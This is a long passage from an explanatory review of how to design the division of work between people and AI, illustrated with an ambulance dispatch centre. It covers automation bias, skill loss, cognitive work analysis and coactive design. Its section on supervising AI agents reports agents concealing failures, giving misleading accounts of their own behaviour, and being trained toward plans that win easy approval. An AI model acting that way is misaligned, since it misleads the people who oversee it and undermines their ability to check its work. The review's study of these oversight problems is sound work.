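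Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Explaining the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent the crashes either. The researchers concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act. The percentage can't be applied to ordinary driving, because the study took place on a test track and a garbage bag is not a very alarming obstacle. But the result casts doubt on any safeguard that only checks where people are looking. Similarly, the dispatch centre could record that a dispatcher opened every proposal before approving it and still not know whether she had considered any of them.

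The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers, and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. According to Conklin and colleagues, such excessive trust grows when people have several tasks at once and the automation's reliability stays constant. But in an older study by Sinaiko, which Bainbridge quotes, operators left most assignments to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Bainbridge thinks people's beliefs about the computer's abilities matter here.

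Recent AI gives people new reasons to trust it when they shouldn't. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Expertise does not remove this bias, and experts are especially prone to it just outside their own field.

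### Loss of skill

Much of the older evidence that skills fade comes from aviation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites *Flying the Needles*, a study which reported that flight-deck automation eroded airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills. Airlines have responded by encouraging pilots to fly by hand now and then.

In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. They compared only examinations that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648.

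That is a large drop in a short time, but the study was observational. Doctors may have used the AI for different patients from those they examined without it, and other things at the centres may have changed. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors lost a skill or a habit. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark suspicious spots might search as well as before after a week without it. The difference matters to the dispatch centre because a refresher shift could restore a habit, whereas rebuilding a skill might take months.

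Bainbridge's prediction about the next generation is harder to test because it concerns people who never learned the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI while learning a task hinders people from developing the reasoning it requires, so some users may never become experts. They also cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. Because that finding concerns people using the model, it is weak evidence of what they could still do without it.

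### Where the costs stay small

These effects do not appear everywhere. Bainbridge herself cites Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The study suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things.

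The National Academies also review experiments in which people and automation took turns at the controls. Various studies found that taking turns reduced workload, made people more engaged during their manual periods, improved joint performance and helped people retain their skills. Automation can therefore reduce workload without eroding people's skills if they regularly do some of the work by hand. A related system in US Air Force fighters takes control only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives but warn that it may make pilots complacent.

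Some driving studies found an unsuitable level of workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving, according to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025).

People who work with recent AI do not always defer to it either. Conklin and colleagues describe a long-term study in which security analysts in a working operations centre used a language model mainly to make sense of events and gather context, and seldom to reach a final verdict. These analysts could ask the model for help when they wanted it, unlike a dispatcher whose screen presents a finished choice every minute.

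### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues believe that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents in a severe form. Agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, and testing cannot cover everything they might do, so people have to supervise them during operation. The supervisor is often also the user, who wants the job finished. She must follow plans, tool calls and explanations that appear faster than she can read them, and the agent's account of its own behaviour may be misleading. They argue that as she does less of the work herself, she loses the awareness, critical habits and expertise that supervision requires.

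Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate an AI agent, a possibility Bainbridge did not consider. Tired supervisors approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training may favour such plans, which make careful supervision even less likely. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever approval counts as success and people approve plans without examining them.

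This is a position paper, and the support for its claims varies.

| Claim | Data on AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail in ways that are hard to see | Studies of agents that invented tools or concealed failures | Research on misleading explanations by language models |
| Supervisors stop examining what they approve | Studies of programmers using coding agents; personal accounts, one of them an anonymous forum post | Older automation; experiments with decision aids |
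| Long use weakens skill and critical thinking | No measurement over time | Colonoscopy; essay writing with a chatbot; Bainbridge |
| Careless approvals train agents to seek easy approval | No demonstration in agents at work | Users' preference for chatbots that flatter them |

The paper's central claim is thus the one that depends most on analogy. The analogy is reasonable, because people who forget knowledge they don't use will do so whatever machine makes it unnecessary. But it cannot show how quickly agents would cause the loss, or whether supervising them teaches people something useful in return. Field research on agents has begun. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it. These tasks may well make different demands on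 a person's skill.

Some object to Mitchell and colleagues' argument on the grounds that people may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt, and personal accounts of fatigue from a technology's first years cannot settle the question. Others expect supervision to become unnecessary as alignment improves, meaning that AI more reliably does what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that existing rules already require oversight. If agents do become much more reliable, Bainbridge's reasoning implies that people will be even less prepared for the remaining failures.

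Their remedies fall into six groups. The first slows the user down at important moments, for example by requiring a dispatcher to record her own choice of vehicle before seeing the AI's, or to name the assumption her approval depends on. The second saves her attention by limiting what the agent may do without permission, grouping related actions for review, and having software check whatever requires no judgement. The third measures the supervision. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if nobody asks for more information when the stakes rise, the dispatchers may have stopped checking. The other three are training that includes regular practice without AI, schedules with breaks and rotation, and the design of the supervisor's role.

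Many of these ideas come from earlier research in other settings, and a few are new proposals. They have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. Recording a choice before seeing the AI's also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. The centre could limit the extra work by asking for an independent choice on one call in twenty.

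Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Frequent planted errors could have the same effect, though a few might do little harm to trust and would provide direct evidence of whether anyone is checking. At the dispatch centre, the software would also have to intercept any planted error the dispatcher approved before an ambulance set off for the wrong address.

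## Analysing the work before assigning it: cognitive work analysis

Analysts use cognitive work analysis to establish what a system has to achieve, and which limits everyone in it must respect, before they assign the work to any person or machine. It therefore comes before regular practice, planted errors and enforced pauses, which help people supervise a machine whose job has already been settled. An allocation team needs this kind of analysis because its procedure begins with a list of functions. If the team compiles that list by watching today's dispatchers, it will describe a job shaped by today's equipment.

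The framework comes from Risø, a national laboratory in Denmark, where Jens Rasmussen's group studied the reliability of nuclear equipment in the early 1960s. Naikar (2011) recounts in *Cognitive Work Analysis* that the group could design extremely reliable hardware, yet accidents still happened. The researchers therefore examined 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport, and attributed about three quarters of the accidents to human error. The errors arose in unfamiliar situations that no designer could have anticipated or written a procedure for. In nearly every case, however, people could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system.

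Designers cannot list every future emergency, but they can identify limits that will still apply when one happens. An ambulance has room for only so many patients, and a cardiac arrest leaves only minutes to act, whether the day is quiet or there is a chemical fire. Analysts call such a limit a constraint, and people and machines must stay within it for the system to perform well. There are usually many ways to work within the constraints.

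### Descriptive, normative and formative analysis

In *Integrated System Design*, Naikar and Elix (2016) distinguish three kinds of work analysis. A normative analysis specifies how people should ideally do the work, a descriptive analysis records how they do it now, and a formative analysis establishes how they could do it effectively. At the dispatch centre, a normative analyst might write out the correct sequence from answering a call to sending a vehicle. A descriptive analyst would sit beside the dispatchers and might notice that they hold one ambulance back near the football ground on match days. A formative analyst would record what patients need, what the ambulances can do and what the law requires, then work out which ways of dispatching are possible within those constraints.

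Normative analysis fails when events don't match the conditions it assumes. Naikar and Elix cite a field study by Bigley and Roberts of an American fire department. The department's procedures prohibited teams from approaching a fire from opposite sides, because one team could push the fire into the other, but a firefighter described an incident in which hosing from opposite sides was the main tactic. The department considered such improvisation legitimate if it served the organisation's goals and was unlikely to hurt anyone.

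Descriptive analysis has a different weakness, which *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* illustrates with Hutchins's work on the ship *Palau*. His step-by-step record of a position fix probably applies only to the fix he watched. When the gyrocompass failed on another occasion, the crew reorganised the task considerably. Such a record also depends on the equipment in use, so it may preserve clumsy habits and miss what people could do with new tools. A new tool then changes the behaviour it was meant to support. This problem is worse with AI because analysts have had few chances to watch people work with it, and it keeps changing.

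Formative analysts still watch people, since observation is one way to discover constraints. Naikar and Elix want formative analysis to complement descriptive techniques. Analysts also cannot entirely ignore existing equipment, because a list of the centre's resources will include the ambulances it already owns.

### The five stages

The framework has five stages, which Naikar calls dimensions, and each deals with a different kind of constraint. An "actor" here means any person or machine that does part of the work.

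| Stage | What goes in | Diagram | Design decisions it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work domain | Purposes, values, functions and resources | Abstraction hierarchy | What information people need; whether a proposed technology serves the purposes |
| Control tasks | The work domain and recurring situations | Contextual activity template; decision ladder | Which decisions need support, and when |
| Strategies | The decisions and possible ways of reaching them | Information flow map | Which ways of working the tools should allow |
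| Social organisation and cooperation | The demands found so far; criteria for sharing work | Diagram of work organisation possibilities | Team size, roles, and the AI's possible parts |
| Worker competencies | All these demands; human abilities and limits | Skills, rules and knowledge taxonomy | Selection, training and the form of displays |

**Work domain.** The abstraction hierarchy grew partly out of a study that Rasmussen and Jensen published in 1973. Six professional technicians thought aloud while they looked for faults in eight kinds of electronic instrument. The researchers recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. The technicians kept shifting between what the equipment was for and what it physically consisted of, and between the whole machine and its components. Rasmussen later turned these two shifts into the axes of a map, the abstraction-decomposition space. The abstraction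 hierarchy is its vertical axis, from purpose down to physical things. A small one for the dispatch centre might look like this:

| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get medical help to the people who need it |
| Values and priorities | Little delay for the most seriously ill; enough ambulances left for the next call; safe crews |
| Functions | Ranking emergencies; matching crews to patients; moving vehicles; keeping districts covered |
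| Physical processes | Driving; radio contact; first aid; resuscitation |
| Physical resources | Ambulances, crews, defibrillators, radios, roads, hospitals |

Lines between the levels link each entry to the reasons for having it, above, and the means of achieving it, below. If the radios fail, the analyst can move up from "radios" to "radio contact" and on to "moving vehicles", then back down to find another means, such as the crews' mobile phones. The diagram can therefore help with failures that nobody foresaw. It also includes no dispatcher and no AI, so it leaves open who will rank the emergencies.

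*Context and Complexity in Telemedicine Evaluation*, a paper on telemedicine in surgery, explains that teams typically carry out this stage before they develop or buy a system. According to its companion paper, *Modeling the Implementation Context of a Telemedicine Service*, the model helps analysts investigate how new technology affects the purposes of the whole domain. If a supplier promised the dispatch centre a shorter average delay, buyers using the hierarchy would also ask what happens to cover in the outlying districts.

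**Control tasks.** Analysts next consider what has to happen in recurring situations. They use a grid called the contextual activity template, with situations along one side and functions along the other, and mark the situations in which each function can arise. The dispatch centre's situations might include a quiet night, an evening surge, a major incident and a computer failure. "Matching crews to patients" would be marked under all four, so someone must be able to do it while the computer is down.

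For each important cell, the decision ladder sets out what an actor may need to find out and decide. The left side goes up from an alert, through gathering information, to identifying the situation. At the top, the actor compares options and their consequences with the goals. The right side goes down from defining the task, through choosing a procedure, to carrying it out. Analysts can write the steps as questions: Which ambulances are free? How ill is this patient? Which vehicles could go, and how would sending each one affect the neighbouring district? What must the crew take with them?

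People do not have to follow every step of the ladder. A dispatcher who hears that a patient has stopped breathing may go straight from the alert to sending the nearest vehicle. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledges that the ladder looks like an old-fashioned model of the mind, which turns inputs into outputs in a fixed order, but says that actors can start anywhere, skip steps and repeat them. The boxes on the ladder also do not specify how an actor gets its answer, so the same ladder can describe both a dispatcher who recognises a pattern and an AI that calculates a probability.

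**Strategies.** People can usually make the same decision in several ways. Rasmussen and Jensen's technicians could recognise a familiar pattern of symptoms, or they could guess at a fault, work out what readings it would produce and compare them with the actual ones. Because the second method took so much effort, they did not favour it. An information flow map shows the operations and knowledge that each method requires.

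Analysts include methods that people avoid, because a machine may make them practical. A busy dispatcher may send the nearest suitable vehicle because checking every vehicle against the calls likely in the next hour would take too long by hand. An AI could do that check, but the tools should still let her switch to the quick method when she distrusts the forecast. This stage is less mature than the earlier ones. In *A structured approach to the strategies analysis phase of cognitive work analysis*, Cornelissen, Salmon and colleagues note that the later stages have been relatively neglected and propose a more systematic method, which they tried out on an Apple iPod.

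**Social organisation and cooperation.** Only now do particular actors appear, and analysts consider who could do the work before anyone decides who should. Rasmussen and Vicente describe six criteria that influence how people share work:

- the actors' competence
- their access to information or to the means of acting
- the need to limit coordination
- the sharing of workload
- safety and reliability
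- compliance with rules

An analyst can apply the criteria one at a time or together, and shade each actor's portion of a decision ladder. If the aim is to share workload, the AI might gather information and find options while a dispatcher weighs them. The analyst shades the ladder differently if rules require a clinician to judge certain calls.

In his example, Vicente divides the demands of surgery between a surgeon and an anaesthetist, and notes that the division may differ before the operation. Naikar and Elix object that this describes arrangements familiar from common situations. In their diagram of work organisation possibilities, they instead use the criteria to exclude only actors who could not do a piece of work under any circumstances. For example, dispatchers cannot steer an ambulance from the control room, but both they and the driver can choose its route. *Designing for Adaptation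 in Workers’ Individual Behaviors and Collective Structures* (Elix and Naikar, 2020) uses a case study to show how designers can use the diagram.

The last stage, **worker competencies**, uses Rasmussen's distinction between three ways of acting. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, as when a dispatcher types while listening. Rule-based behaviour ties a familiar sign to a response, such as sending the nearest crew to a cardiac arrest. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning through a problem, such as how to keep the region covered after a bridge closes. Bainbridge's argument suggests that training should emphasise knowledge-based behaviour, since an AI that handles routine calls leaves people little practice for unusual ones. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* proposes renaming this stage "actor competencies", so that analysts also specify what a machine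 must be able to do to work with people.

### A fractured leg, a heart attack and a blocked road

The same paper applies these ideas to ambulance dispatch in what it calls a preliminary, hypothetical example. It takes the setting from two studies published in 1998 and 1999 and adds an imagined AI.

In its first case, one dispatcher has two patients, one with a fractured leg and one with a heart attack. The AI finds the closest ambulance with first-aid staff for the leg and the closest with staff trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation for the heart attack. That may be good enough on a busy night, but on a quieter one the dispatcher may notice that the first-aid crew is nearer to the heart attack patient than the crew assigned to him. She sends both ambulances to him, so that the first-aid crew can do what it can until the other arrives. If the first-aid crew were four minutes away and the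 other nine, the heart attack patient would get help five minutes sooner, but the patient with the fractured leg would have to wait.

This case suggests that whatever options the programmer includes, someone will occasionally think of another, and a screen with only "approve" and "reject" gives the dispatcher no way to use it. It doesn't prove that the dispatcher knows something the AI cannot. Both could know the distances and the crews' qualifications, and a programmer could easily let the AI propose two vehicles for one patient.

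The paper then adds a major incident in which hundreds of people have novel chemical burns and other injuries. The dispatchers consult medical staff and send vehicles with particular equipment and crews to the burns patients. The AI continues to assign ambulances to the region's other emergencies by its standard criteria, fitting these assignments around the dispatchers' decisions. The dispatchers may change their plans in response. The division of work between them is not fixed, and neither simply approves what the other proposes.

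In the second case, the AI has calculated the fastest route for an ambulance. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a temporary blockage and suggests a detour to the driver. When the driver reaches the blockage, he sees he can get round it by crossing part of an adjacent golf course, which may be acceptable in a serious emergency. The AI detects the change of direction and calculates a new route from there. The table lists what the example implies about each actor's view.

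| Actor | What this actor can know | What this actor may not know alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The fastest route on its map; the ambulance's direction | A blockage that nobody has reported to it |
| Dispatcher's colleague | That the road is temporarily blocked | That an ambulance is heading for it |
| Dispatcher | The colleague's news and the ambulance's destination | What the ground beside the road is like |
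| Driver | That an ambulance can cross the golf course | A second blockage further on |

The differences in knowledge matter more here because they come from each actor's location. A better route-planning model would not detect the golf course unless it also had a camera on the ambulance or a recent report. Even then, somebody would have to judge whether this patient's condition justified driving across it. New sensors can move entries from one row to another, so designers have to check the table against the equipment they plan to install.

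The case suggests that the driver must be free to leave the AI's route without waiting for permission, and that the AI must then plan a new route from his new position. The dispatcher also needs a quick way to record the blockage. Otherwise the AI will reroute this ambulance but send the next one down the same road.

The golf course also shows a weakness in the small hierarchy for the centre, which lists "roads" among its resources. If the analyst had written "ground that an ambulance can cross", the diagram would have included the driver's solution. A formative analysis can allow for unforeseen events only if the analyst describes the resources broadly enough.

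### Self-organisation

The driver, the dispatcher and her colleague divided the route planning among themselves without anyone assigning it. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes this as self-organisation. Individuals adjust what they do to their circumstances, and a new pattern of work emerges from their actions. If the pattern suits the situation, it becomes stable and begins to guide what each person does next. When the situation changes, people start to depart from it.

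The evidence comes from field studies of human teams. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that US aircraft carriers had a rigid formal hierarchy, but during complex operations people of lower rank made critical decisions without their superiors' approval. No plan specified when this would happen or who would take which role. In the fire department that Bigley and Roberts studied, the first captain to arrive took command, at least temporarily, and filled other positions only as the incident required. Senior officers could defer to a junior colleague who knew more about the particular danger. Naikar and Elix also cite a study of surgical teams, in which an anaesthetist might help the scrub nurse when the circulating nurse was busy.

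Naikar and Elix conclude from such cases that complex systems usually have no single best division of work. A division that suits an ordinary evening may be wrong for a chemical fire, and nobody can prepare a separate one for every possible event. Central coordination may be too slow, and the people at the centre may know too little. Naikar and Elix therefore want designers to identify the set of workable divisions and support them all. This goes further than automation that changes its share of the work at a preset point. If an AI takes over all minor calls once they exceed sixty an hour, its designer has still decided in advance when the division will change and what will replace it.

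The dispatch centre's rules might let any dispatcher take over a colleague's calls, but this will achieve little if each screen shows only one district or if nobody has practised the handover. Naikar and Elix therefore want the team structure, screens, training and automation to support the same set of possible divisions of work. They argue that people will adapt anyway, under pressure and when the stakes are high, and that their tools shouldn't make this harder.

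Letting roles shift carries risks. People in the field studies often knew each other's work and could see or hear when a colleague needed help. An AI that cannot detect such a shift may continue as before, and a dispatcher may wrongly assume that it has picked up a call she has dropped. Flexible roles can also leave it unclear who answers for a decision. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* accepts that self-organisation is imperfect but maintains that the alternatives are often unworkable when conditions change fast. The centre could limit the risk by requiring that each emergency always has one named owner, even when the division of work varies.

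### How well the method has held up

Practitioners have used cognitive work analysis for much more than dividing work. *Work Domain Analysis* (2005), from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, reports that it was applied in several major defence projects, for purposes that included defining training needs. The application most relevant to dividing work was a crew design that Naikar helped develop for an airborne early-warning aircraft when the aircraft was still only a concept. The crew's size, hierarchy and roles could change. On some missions, a deputy could relieve the mission commander of administrative duties, and on others the same person could do different work or allow colleagues to rest.

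The Royal Australian Air Force adopted the design. Experts judged it better than the others they had considered, and the analysis led to changes in the aircraft's specifications before the government signed the contract, at no extra cost. But Naikar says there is no empirical evidence that the crew design was effective, or better than one from another technique. Even trials in a finished aircraft would not easily separate the benefit of the crew structure from that of the screens. She reviewed four such defence projects, and none had tested its results experimentally. The projects offer respectable evidence that the method is useful to a project team, though much of it comes from people who developed the method.

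The controlled experiments have mostly tested displays built on the abstraction hierarchy, which have generally improved performance on complex or non-routine tasks. These results support the analysis of the work domain, but provide little evidence about whether the later stages produce a better division of work.

The effort that cognitive work analysis requires is a serious obstacle to using it. Naikar describes the method as hard to learn and hard to perform well, and the work grows when analysts study a whole network of teams instead of one person with one machine. Waterson, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, rated a selection of methods for analysing sociotechnical systems and safety, a group that includes cognitive work analysis. They found gaps in usability and in how well the methods cover outside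 influences.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* reports that, in an extensive analysis for military aircraft, the final team design seemed to depend more on a broad conception of the work than on the details. The analysts could not be sure, however, that they would have reached that conception without the details. Naikar and Elix also allow a team with limited time to derive the demands from the work domain alone. The dispatch centre could save time by making one hierarchy for the whole service and drawing decision ladders only for the decisions that the AI will affect.

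Two analysts may not produce the same model. Cornelissen, McClure and colleagues, in *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram*, tested a diagram for the strategies stage and found that individual analysts' performance was only average. Pooling their models improved reliability and validity. They recommend that analysts work alone first, then combine their models as a group or have another analyst combine them. This requires several trained people, which adds to a project's cost. The study tested only this diagram, not the whole framework.

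Experienced analysts also disagree about how to set up a model. Burns and Vicente modelled the design of a nuclear control panel with a separate work domain for each group involved, such as structural engineers and management. Rasmussen and his colleagues modelled a hospital's work domains independently of the staff, then marked which parts concerned nurses, doctors and managers. Naikar prefers the second approach because roles can change while the domains stay much the same. She first wrote her guidance as steps, but replaced them with themes that analysts can consider in any order. The themes are closer to how experts work, but they probably make two beginners more likely to produce different models.

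The first three stages name no actors, which is useful when an AI's abilities change. If the centre's AI learns to interpret a caller's breathing, patients will still need a suitable crew in time, and the decision ladder for assigning vehicles will change little. The team can concentrate on who could now do which part of the work and what skills people still need. Some new abilities, however, will affect the earlier stages too. For instance, an AI that can instruct a bystander in resuscitation by video gives the centre a new means of achieving its purpose.

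Representing the AI itself is harder. Some analysts have taken Vicente's definition of a work domain to exclude automation. Naikar thinks the model can include a machine's relatively permanent properties but not its behaviour. This suits a radio, whose range stays the same for years, better than an AI that misjudges different calls after each update, because the properties dispatchers most need to know about such an AI are the least permanent. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledges that the method's treatment of "intelligent" machines needs more work. It also reports that, as of 2023, nobody had demonstrated using the method to design a self-organising system of people and AI.

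## Designing how people and AI depend on each other

Cognitive work analysis can show who could choose a vehicle, but people and machines that share the job also depend on each other while they do it. A dispatcher who approves the AI's choices needs to know when the AI is using an old vehicle position, and the AI needs to be told that she has just promised an ambulance to a colleague. Coactive design is a method for finding such needs and turning them into requirements. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) introduced it for engineers who want robots to work less like tools and more like teammates.

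Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that function allocation divides a task into parts and gives each part to someone, but leaves out the coordination that makes the work joint. Automation that changes its share of the work during operation doesn't solve this, because its designers can hardly predict how each change will affect everyone else.

### Required and optional dependence

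The method starts from capacity, which is everything a party needs to do an activity competently on its own, including knowledge, skill, energy and time. A party that lacks any of these is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties to a joint activity manage their dependencies.

Some of these relationships are required, or "hard", because the work cannot go ahead without help. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are optional, or "soft", because a party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a message that a colleague is running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle the optional kind, but they have not measured this.

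Setting up one dependency often creates another. A blind person depends on a guide dog to find the way, and the dog then needs the person to control where they go, a need that didn't exist before there was a dog. The need to tell an AI why a crew is unavailable arises in the same way.

To support these relationships, a system has to meet three requirements, each of which applies in both directions:

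- Observability: each party lets the others see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each party acts predictably enough for the others to rely on it when they plan their own actions.
- Directability: each party can influence what the others do and can accept influence from them. Orders count, but so do suggestions and warnings.

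Designers should aim for enough of each, not the maximum, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### Interdependence analysis

Designers derive the detailed requirements from a table. To fill it in, they break the task into parts and identify the capacities each part needs. Then they list the possible teams, each with one performer and one or more supporters, and rate each member with a colour.

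| Colour | For the performer | For a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but needs help | Must help, or the performer will fail |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

An orange supporter marks a required dependence, and a yellow or green one marks an optional one. If every supporter is red, the performer has to work alone, so engineers should focus on making that performer reliable.

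The designers ask who must observe, predict or direct what in each relationship they choose to support. Johnson and colleagues demonstrate this on a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one, and a person could help with that judgement. To do so, the person had to see the obstacle, and the robot had to ask before it went on and then act on the answer. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. After building such a mechanism, the designers check whether it has altered any other relationship in the table, and revise the table if it has.

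*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) converts the colours into points, from 3 for green to 0 for red, and adds them up for each team member. It also likens the method to the Fitts list, and the totals make the two more alike. A high total can hide a single red cell that stops the job. Adding up points by team member also separates performers from their supporters, although the table is meant to bring them together.

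### Redirecting an ambulance that is already on its way

An ambulance is driving to a man with a broken wrist when someone reports that a woman two streets from the ambulance has stopped breathing. The following illustrative table analyses the function "reassign a vehicle already on its way". Its ratings are assumptions that a real centre would have to test.

| Part of the job | AI | Dispatcher | Driver |
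|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the vehicle could reach a more urgent patient | Performs, not always reliably | Could make it more reliable: she may have heard the caller | Could make it more reliable: he knows where he is |
| Judge whether the first patient can wait | Could make it faster: it gathers the call notes | Performs, not always reliably | Cannot help |
| Find another vehicle for the first patient | Performs, not always reliably | Could make it more reliable: she knows which vehicles colleagues are holding | Cannot help |
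| Get the new order to the crew | Performs, but needs help: it cannot tell whether anyone has read the message | Could make it more reliable: she can use the radio | Must help: he confirms the order |
| Drive to the new address | Could make it faster: it plans the route | Could make it more reliable: she passes on news of blocked roads | Performs reliably |

The table contains one required dependence, on the driver's confirmation, and seven optional ones. In a surge, the dispatcher might stop passing on news of blocked roads, and the ambulance would still arrive, perhaps late. If the confirmations stopped, nobody in the control room could be sure that the ambulance had turned round. From these relationships the centre could derive five requirements for its screens and software:

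1. Before the dispatcher accepts a redirection, her screen shows both patients and how much longer the first one will wait (observability).
2. The order stays marked as unconfirmed until the driver accepts it (observability).
3. If the driver has not confirmed within 20 seconds, the AI always alerts the dispatcher to use the radio, and never quietly tries another crew (predictability).
4. The driver can refuse with one key and a reason, such as having just reached the first patient, and the AI then proposes another vehicle (directability).
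5. The dispatcher can mark a vehicle as held, and the AI leaves it out of its proposals (directability).

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) applies Malone and Crowston's theory of coordination to people and AI, and the theory can help find gaps in such a list of requirements. Malone and Crowston distinguish between prerequisites, where one activity needs the output of another, shared resources, and simultaneity, where two activities must happen at related times. The driver can't turn towards the woman without her address, and both patients need the same ambulance. Withdrawing that ambulance from the man and sending him a replacement should happen together, but none of the five requirements ensures this. The centre could therefore add a sixth, that the AI presents both changes as one proposal. If no replacement is free, the dispatcher has to accept explicitly that the man will wait without one.

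A complete analysis would repeat the table with other performers. When the AI is down, the dispatcher has to notice the opportunity herself, and the driver's radio reports become her main source of vehicle positions.

### What the robot competitions showed

The original evidence comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013. Twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross mud, hills and debris, connect a hose to a spigot, and drive a car. DARPA restricted the bandwidth to encourage autonomous robots. A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which included members of Johnson's group, used coactive design and accepted a bandwidth penalty so that robot and operator could work together. It won with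 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so fewer falls don't explain IHMC's lead.

To automate part of the hose task, the team's engineers recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not position its hand reliably or verify its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check. Next they played the script one step at a time and showed the operator each action in advance. The operator could now see a mistake coming but had to abandon the script to prevent it. Finally they let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the competition, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, and the team recovered each time.

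The team also kept a way of controlling individual joints. The operator issued 99 per cent of arm commands through a simpler graphical tool, but three of the five hose runs would have failed without joint control. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control would probably have removed the one for individual joints.

*Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that IHMC took first or second place in all three phases of the competition. According to The Robot Report, the team came second at the finals, with an operator who could take control when the robot was stuck. Luck is unlikely to explain such repeated success. But the team was reporting on itself, and nobody ran a comparable team without coactive design, so IHMC's programmers or its walking software may explain much of the result. Johnson and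 colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without coactive design, and claim only that it offers a repeatable way to reach and evaluate them.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues compiled reports from many of the teams, including their own, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* Operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at many levels and switch quickly between them, which supports IHMC's approach. Yet operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, each leading to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that interfaces should minimise the operator's options, and suggest that the best one might be a green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. The dispatch centre faces the same conflict, since each of its requirements gives a busy person more to read or press. It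 could keep the everyday screen simple and put rarely used controls one step away, provided dispatchers practise with them.

The method also neglects robustness and security, according to *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024). Any channel that lets a driver direct the AI also gives an intruder a way to direct it. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) calls the approach promising but hard to put into practice because it requires sophisticated models of shared context and real-time coordination. Vignati, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependence design principles in practice*, address part of this difficulty by giving the machines a formal map of the joint activity to consult while working. They demonstrated it with aerial and ground robots playing capture-the-flag.

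None of these robots was a language-model agent. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) argues that older principles still apply because they reflect the relationship between person and agent, not the agent's architecture, and that more capable agents need them more urgently. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) reports a similar finding from Johnson's research, that more autonomous systems need more attention to collaboration. This is plausible for optional dependence, which can remain even when a machine can do everything alone. But unlike steering a robot for half an hour, work with agents can pass between many people and agents at different times. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) asks how they keep a shared basis for action when this happens. At the dispatch centre, an AI might store a note that a crew is unavailable and still act on it two shifts later, when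 nobody remembers the reason.

### Fourteen heuristics for joint activity

Interdependence analysis takes effort, and a design team may want a quicker way to check a screen it already has. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives fourteen rules of thumb for such a check, grouped under five functions that a joint system has to support.

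| Function | What the design should do |
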